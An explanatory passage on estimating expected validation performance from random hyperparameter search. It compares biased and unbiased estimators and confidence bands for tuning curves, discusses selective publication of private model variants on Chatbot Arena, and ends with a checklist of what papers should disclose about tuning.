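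Under random search, each configuration's validation score is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one score is at most $v$. All $n$ scores are at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$, so the expected best is

$$\theta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)\big] = \sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big],$$

where $F(v^-)$ is the probability that a score is strictly below $v$. Nobody knows $F$, but a finished search with $B$ trials provides $B$ draws from it. Sort the scores so that $v_{(1)}$ is the lowest and $v_{(B)}$ the highest. A share $i/B$ of them is at or below $v_{(i)}$, which gives the estimate

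$$\hat\theta_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

Suppose a search of five trials produced validation scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.81. For a budget of two trials, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 0.780. Someone who can run only two trials should therefore expect a best score of about 0.78 rather than the full search's 0.81. The calculation needs the score of every trial, so a log that records only the best score so far isn't enough.

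Dodge and colleagues used the curve to compare two classifiers that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets up to about 10 trials, and the network had the higher expected score beyond that. The best of the 50 trials scored 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression. A reader who saw only those two scores and had a budget of five trials would choose the network, which has the lower expected score at that budget.

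The comparison also depends on whether the budget is counted in trials or in training time. Training took 39 seconds for the network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression (on different hardware), so all 50 logistic regression trials took about as long as two trials of the network. When the budget is measured in time, the network needs a much larger one to outperform logistic regression.

Readers can also use the curve to estimate how much search it would take to reach a published score. Dodge and colleagues did this for a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that matching the published scores took about 20 random trials for the new model but only two for the simplest baseline. With more trials, every model did substantially better than the paper had reported. The estimates assume that the original team searched at random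 over similar ranges, but the paper didn't describe its search.

### The choice between two estimators

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average for any budget above one, unless the scores don't vary. The formula treats a small search as draws with replacement from the recorded scores. It can therefore draw the same trial twice, which can't improve the best score, whereas a real random search draws a new configuration each time.

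Their alternative draws without replacement:

$$\hat\theta_n^{\,U} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $n$ trials in which $v_{(i)}$ is the best. For the five scores above and a budget of two, there are ten possible pairs, so the weights are 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, and the estimate is 0.786. Drawing with replacement gives 0.780 because a fifth of the pairs are the same trial drawn twice, and those pairs average 0.756.

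This small difference can change which method looks better. Suppose another method is less sensitive to tuning and scores 0.77, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.79 in its five trials. The table compares it with the original method, called the variable method here.

| Budget | Variable method, with replacement | Steady method, with replacement | Variable method, without replacement | Steady method, without replacement |
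|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.756 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.790 |

Both estimators show the curves crossing, but they give different winners at a budget of two. Tang and colleagues found a similar case in simulations based on real document classifiers. With 25 trials, the estimate with replacement on average wrongly ranked a simple network above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25.

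Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their estimator is biased but argued that bias isn't the only thing that matters. The unbiased estimator varied more from one search to the next, and in their simulations it had a higher mean squared error than their estimator, which samples with replacement. They also took many small samples from 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, and the unbiased estimator gave the worse classifier the higher score more often.

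The reason is clearest when the budget equals the number of trials, as it did in that comparison. The unbiased estimate is then the best score observed, so one lucky trial determines it. With 25 trials, the biased estimator gives the best score a weight of 64% and spreads the rest over lower scores. The comparison covered only one pair of classifiers, at the budget where the unbiased estimator varies most, so it doesn't show that the biased one is always safer. If the two estimators rank the classifiers differently, it is better to run more trials.

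### Confidence bands

Two estimators can also agree on a wrong answer. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials each from the data on document classifiers. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the other it never did.

The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty poorly because a resample can't contain a score higher than the best one observed. In simulated searches of 50 trials, Tang and colleagues found that the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

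Lourie and colleagues construct a band that contains the whole curve with a chosen probability:

1. Sort the $B$ scores. If scores vary continuously, the value of $F$ at the $i$-th lowest follows a beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $B+1-i$, whatever the shape of $F$.
2. Use these distributions to put an interval around $F$ at every score, widening the intervals until all of them hold at once with, say, 80% probability.
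3. Raise the limits to the power $n$, which gives limits on the distribution of the best of $n$ trials.
4. Read off the median best score under each limit, and repeat for every budget.

They use the median because a rare but enormous score could shift the mean by any amount, so no band for the mean is possible unless the metric has a known range.

The method needs many trials. In their experiments, bounding the curve from above for the first $n$ trials at 80% confidence took about $6.25n$ trials. A search of 48 trials therefore gives an upper bound for only the first seven or eight, and a claim about budgets up to 50 would require more than 300. But 48 trials can be enough if one method is clearly better. When they compared the language model DeBERTaV3 with its predecessor, the bands separated, which they consider strong evidence that the newer model is better at every budget.

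### Limits of tuning curves

Both the curves and the bands assume that trials are independent draws. This holds for random search but not for Bayesian optimisation or tuning by hand. Lourie and colleagues suggest using random search to measure how hard a method is to tune, then any other algorithm to find the configuration to deploy. This approach fails when so many hyperparameters matter that random search rarely finds a good combination.

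The curve also depends on the search space. A method looks easy to tune if its developers already know where the good settings are and search only there. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience helped narrow the search ranges for a familiar model. Giving every method the same number of trials doesn't solve this. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method 50 rounds but fixed the network's learning rate and the batch size for all of them, and one of the weaker methods caught up when they used larger batches.

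Finally, the curve describes validation scores, so part of its rise is luck. In the earlier example of 50 equally good blood-cell classifiers, the curve would climb from 90% to about 92.1% even though the extra trials gained nothing. To measure what the search really gained, a team can still rank the trials by validation score but apply the weights from either formula to their test scores. This gives the expected test score of the configuration that a shorter search would have picked. This method is safe only if nobody uses those test scores to choose anything.

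Even without a curve, readers who know the tuning budgets can fairly safely credit a method that wins with the smaller budget, since more tuning would only be expected to extend its lead. A win with the larger budget could be due to either the method or the budget.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

None of this helps if a team doesn't disclose all of its attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores, and the gap between two language models' scores determines how often one is expected to beat the other. A language model that leads by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes.

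Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues argue that choosing which score to publish inflates scores in the same way as any other choice of the best of many. Several of them work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

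To test this, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, because two identical models with intervals of about plus or minus 21 points would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company benefits from this noise if it can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one.

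The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response that accompanied the reply, objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. In Arena's simulation, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of only about 11 points.

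The size of the bias depends heavily on the number of votes. With intervals as wide as those of the two identical copies, the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high. Votes cast after the variant is chosen don't have this bias, much like a test set used once. If the old votes still count, the new ones reduce the bias but don't remove it, so 2,000 new votes would lower an 11-point excess to about 7 points.

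If the variants really differ in quality, a company that tests 27 and releases the best may well have a better model, and new votes will confirm it. But the leaderboard doesn't show that a rival with a similar score tested only one. Arena says all companies may test as many variants as its capacity allows, while Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories in the months they examined.

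They recommended publishing the scores of all variants and limiting how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena still lets companies test multiple variants and shares the results with them privately. Arena marks the score of a model that was tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

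A leaderboard can also list a different model from the one people can use. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was a version customised to appeal to human voters. More votes for that version wouldn't have corrected the impression it gave of the standard model.

### What to disclose

In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the winning hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. By contrast, *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, lists the values it searched. It also tunes every baseline with the same search budget as its own method, because published settings transfer poorly between models.

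For each method in a comparison, including the baselines, a report should state:

- how many configurations the team tried, including abandoned and manual attempts, and how much computing time they took
- which hyperparameters it searched, over what ranges and with what algorithm
- which data and metric decided the winner, and how often anyone looked at the test scores
- the winning configuration, with its validation score next to its test score
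- the validation scores of all trials, or a tuning curve with a confidence band if the search was random
- how many seeds and splits the reported score covers, and whether it is an average or the best of them
- whether the team ran the baseline itself or copied its score, and from where
- how many other variants the team submitted to the same benchmark without publishing their scores
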